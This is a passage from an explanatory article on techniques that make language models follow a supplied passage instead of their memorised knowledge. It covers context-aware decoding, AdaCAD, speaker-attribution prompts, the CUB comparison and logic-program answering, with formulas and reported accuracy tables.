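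A high score on questions about invented facts shows that a model can read, but not that it ignores its memory when it has a relevant one. A model that read the passage only when it couldn't answer from memory would also score well, because it has no memory of invented facts. It would answer correctly about an invented war, but if asked about World War I, it would answer "Germany" whatever the passage said. To detect this habit, a researcher has to use a subject the model knows and change what the passage states.

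### Subtracting the remembered answer

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changes how a model chooses each word. The system runs the model twice for every token, once with the passage and once without it, and combines the results:

adjusted score = (1 + α) · logit(y | c, x) − α · logit(y | x)

A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token y before it turns the scores into probabilities. The passage is c, the question is x, and α sets the strength of the adjustment, with α = 0 meaning no adjustment. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts. The table shows the calculation with invented scores for the Taiwan passage.

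| Next word | With the passage | Without the passage | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2 × 2.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 |
| Germany | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

The model would normally answer "Germany", because 2.5 is more than 2.0, but after the adjustment it answers "Taiwan". If these were the only two candidates, the adjustment would raise the probability of "Taiwan" from 38% to 95%.

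The method requires no training. It raised the accuracy of the original 30-billion-parameter Llama from 9.6% to 37.7% on Longpre and colleagues' altered passages, and from 23.8% to 34.0% on the unaltered ones. On the altered passages, it helped the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on these questions, much less. FLAN-T5's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on those passages but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered ones.

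The answer still depends on memory, because the formula subtracts the remembered scores. Suppose the passage correctly names Germany, and "Germany" scores 5.0 both with and without the passage. Its adjusted score is also 5.0. If "April" scores 3.0 with the passage and 0.5 without it, its adjusted score is 5.5. The model then answers "April", because "Germany" is penalized more for its high score without the passage.

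In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found this kind of overcorrection when they tested Llama 3 70B. They asked the model 500 questions and inserted its answers into the passages so that the passages would agree with its memory.

| Method | Accuracy when the passage contradicts memory | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 79.6% | 64.0% |
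| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD resets α for each token according to how much the passage changes the model's predictions. This avoids most of the damage from context-aware decoding but keeps less than half of the gain. On five ordinary question sets, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.6% with AdaCAD and 59.2% with context-aware decoding, even though the researchers tuned α on each set for the latter. Ordinary decoding averaged 62.9% on the same sets, so neither method raised the average.

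Context-aware decoding did even worse in a later comparison, *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested four open models. Their average scores fell from 35–45% with ordinary decoding to 13–28% with context-aware decoding. Llama 3 8B kept writing after giving the answer, Qwen2.5 7B stopped too soon and wrote "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming", and Mistral 7B sometimes produced strings of underscores. The scoring required an exact match, so it rejected some answers that contained the right name.

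Scores fell even on questions where the passage corrected a wrong memory, which are the ones the method is meant to help with. Qwen's score fell from 89.5% to 25.8%, perhaps because it already followed the passage so often that little was left to correct. That can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3 8B fell from 59.5% to 21.8% on such questions but rose from 47.8% to 77.9% on the altered passages that Wang and colleagues used. The benefit evidently depends heavily on the test as well as the model.

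The method also does little to stop a model from filling gaps in the passage from memory. If the passage names no enemy, it may not raise the score of any alternative to "Germany", which can then still have the highest score after the subtraction. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) points out that such methods assume that either the passage or the model's memory contains the answer, so they cannot handle questions that neither can answer.

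Running the model twice also doubles the computation, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes. And developers need the model's raw scores, which companies often don't provide for commercial models.

### Attributing the passage to a speaker

A developer who can't get the scores can still change the prompt. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, attributed the passage to an invented speaker. The prompt begins "Bob said", quotes the passage, and asks the question with "in Bob's opinion" at the end. They reasoned that people can answer a factual question from memory, but have to pay attention to what someone said to report that person's opinion.

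One experiment tested GPT-3.5 on altered passages, using only questions the model could answer correctly from memory. Some prompts also included up to 16 worked examples. The table shows the memorization ratio.

| Prompt | No examples | Examples with true passages | Examples with altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and question | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| With "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
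| With Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| With Bob's opinion and an instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Examples with true passages made the model rely on memory more. This fits the finding that training examples do not discourage recall when memory and the passage agree. Altered examples in the prompt reduced this reliance more than any change of wording, even though they did not change the model's weights. In a second task, identifying how two people or organizations in a text are related, the Bob prompt with an instruction reduced the ratio only from 22.5% to 15.9%.

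GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones mostly follow a lone contradicting statement even when it isn't attributed to Bob. But no prompt can prevent a model from using its memory. The model still has the question and its weights, so if Bob mentions a war without naming the enemy, it may assume that he means Germany. Instructions to forget have similar limits. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) cites an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa in which models assessed companies' risks from old earnings calls. Telling the models to use only information available up to a given time didn't completely stop them from using later knowledge.

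### How the methods compare

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on 11 models. The techniques included prompts, fine-tuning similar to KAFT, removing attention heads with PH3, and two variants of context-aware decoding, but not the original version. Each model received helpful passages, irrelevant passages and passages that contradicted its memory.

On single sentences with one changed fact, prompting, fine-tuning and PH3 brought almost every model close to a perfect score. On more realistic material, such as Wikipedia passages and web evidence for fact-checking, the techniques' net effect was close to zero when averaged over the three types of passage, because those that helped with one type tended to hurt with another. When PH3 removed the heads that favor memory, for example, models followed contradicting passages more often but became worse at ignoring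 irrelevant ones. Prompting had the most consistent results and required few resources.

These averages don't quite measure how well a technique suits an evidence-only pipeline. When a passage is irrelevant, *CUB* counts the remembered answer as correct, and Shaier and colleagues likewise propose that an ideal system should answer correctly from memory. An evidence-only system should decline to answer in that case, so a technique could score well on *CUB* by answering from memory when it shouldn't.

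### Handing the last step to a program

A developer can keep the model's memory out of the last step by giving that step to ordinary software. A language model first translates the selection into formal statements, and a logic program then works out what follows from them. For the edited sentence about 1917, the program might receive:

declared_war(united_states, taiwan)

fought(X, Y) if declared_war(X, Y)

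When asked whom the United States fought, the program returns "Taiwan". If the selection names no enemy, the program finds no match and the system declines to answer. The program has no stored information about Germany, so it can't override the evidence or fill the gap. The text search at the end of Sanyal and colleagues' system and the Lean checker that accepts only certified evidence have the same advantage.

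But a model still has to do the translation, and it could write "germany" in the first line. Withholding the question during translation would make that less likely, and software could reject any name that doesn't appear in the source sentence. Checking the relation between the names is harder, because a model trained on accounts of the war might translate a threat of war as a declaration of war, and the names would still match.

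The second line is a problem too, because the passage doesn't state that countries fight after declaring war. If an engineer writes such rules, the system can answer only the kinds of question the engineer expected. If the model writes them, they come from its weights, though a user can read them and object. Ali's train journey needs another fact of this kind, that Marseille is in France, and without it the program would return nothing.
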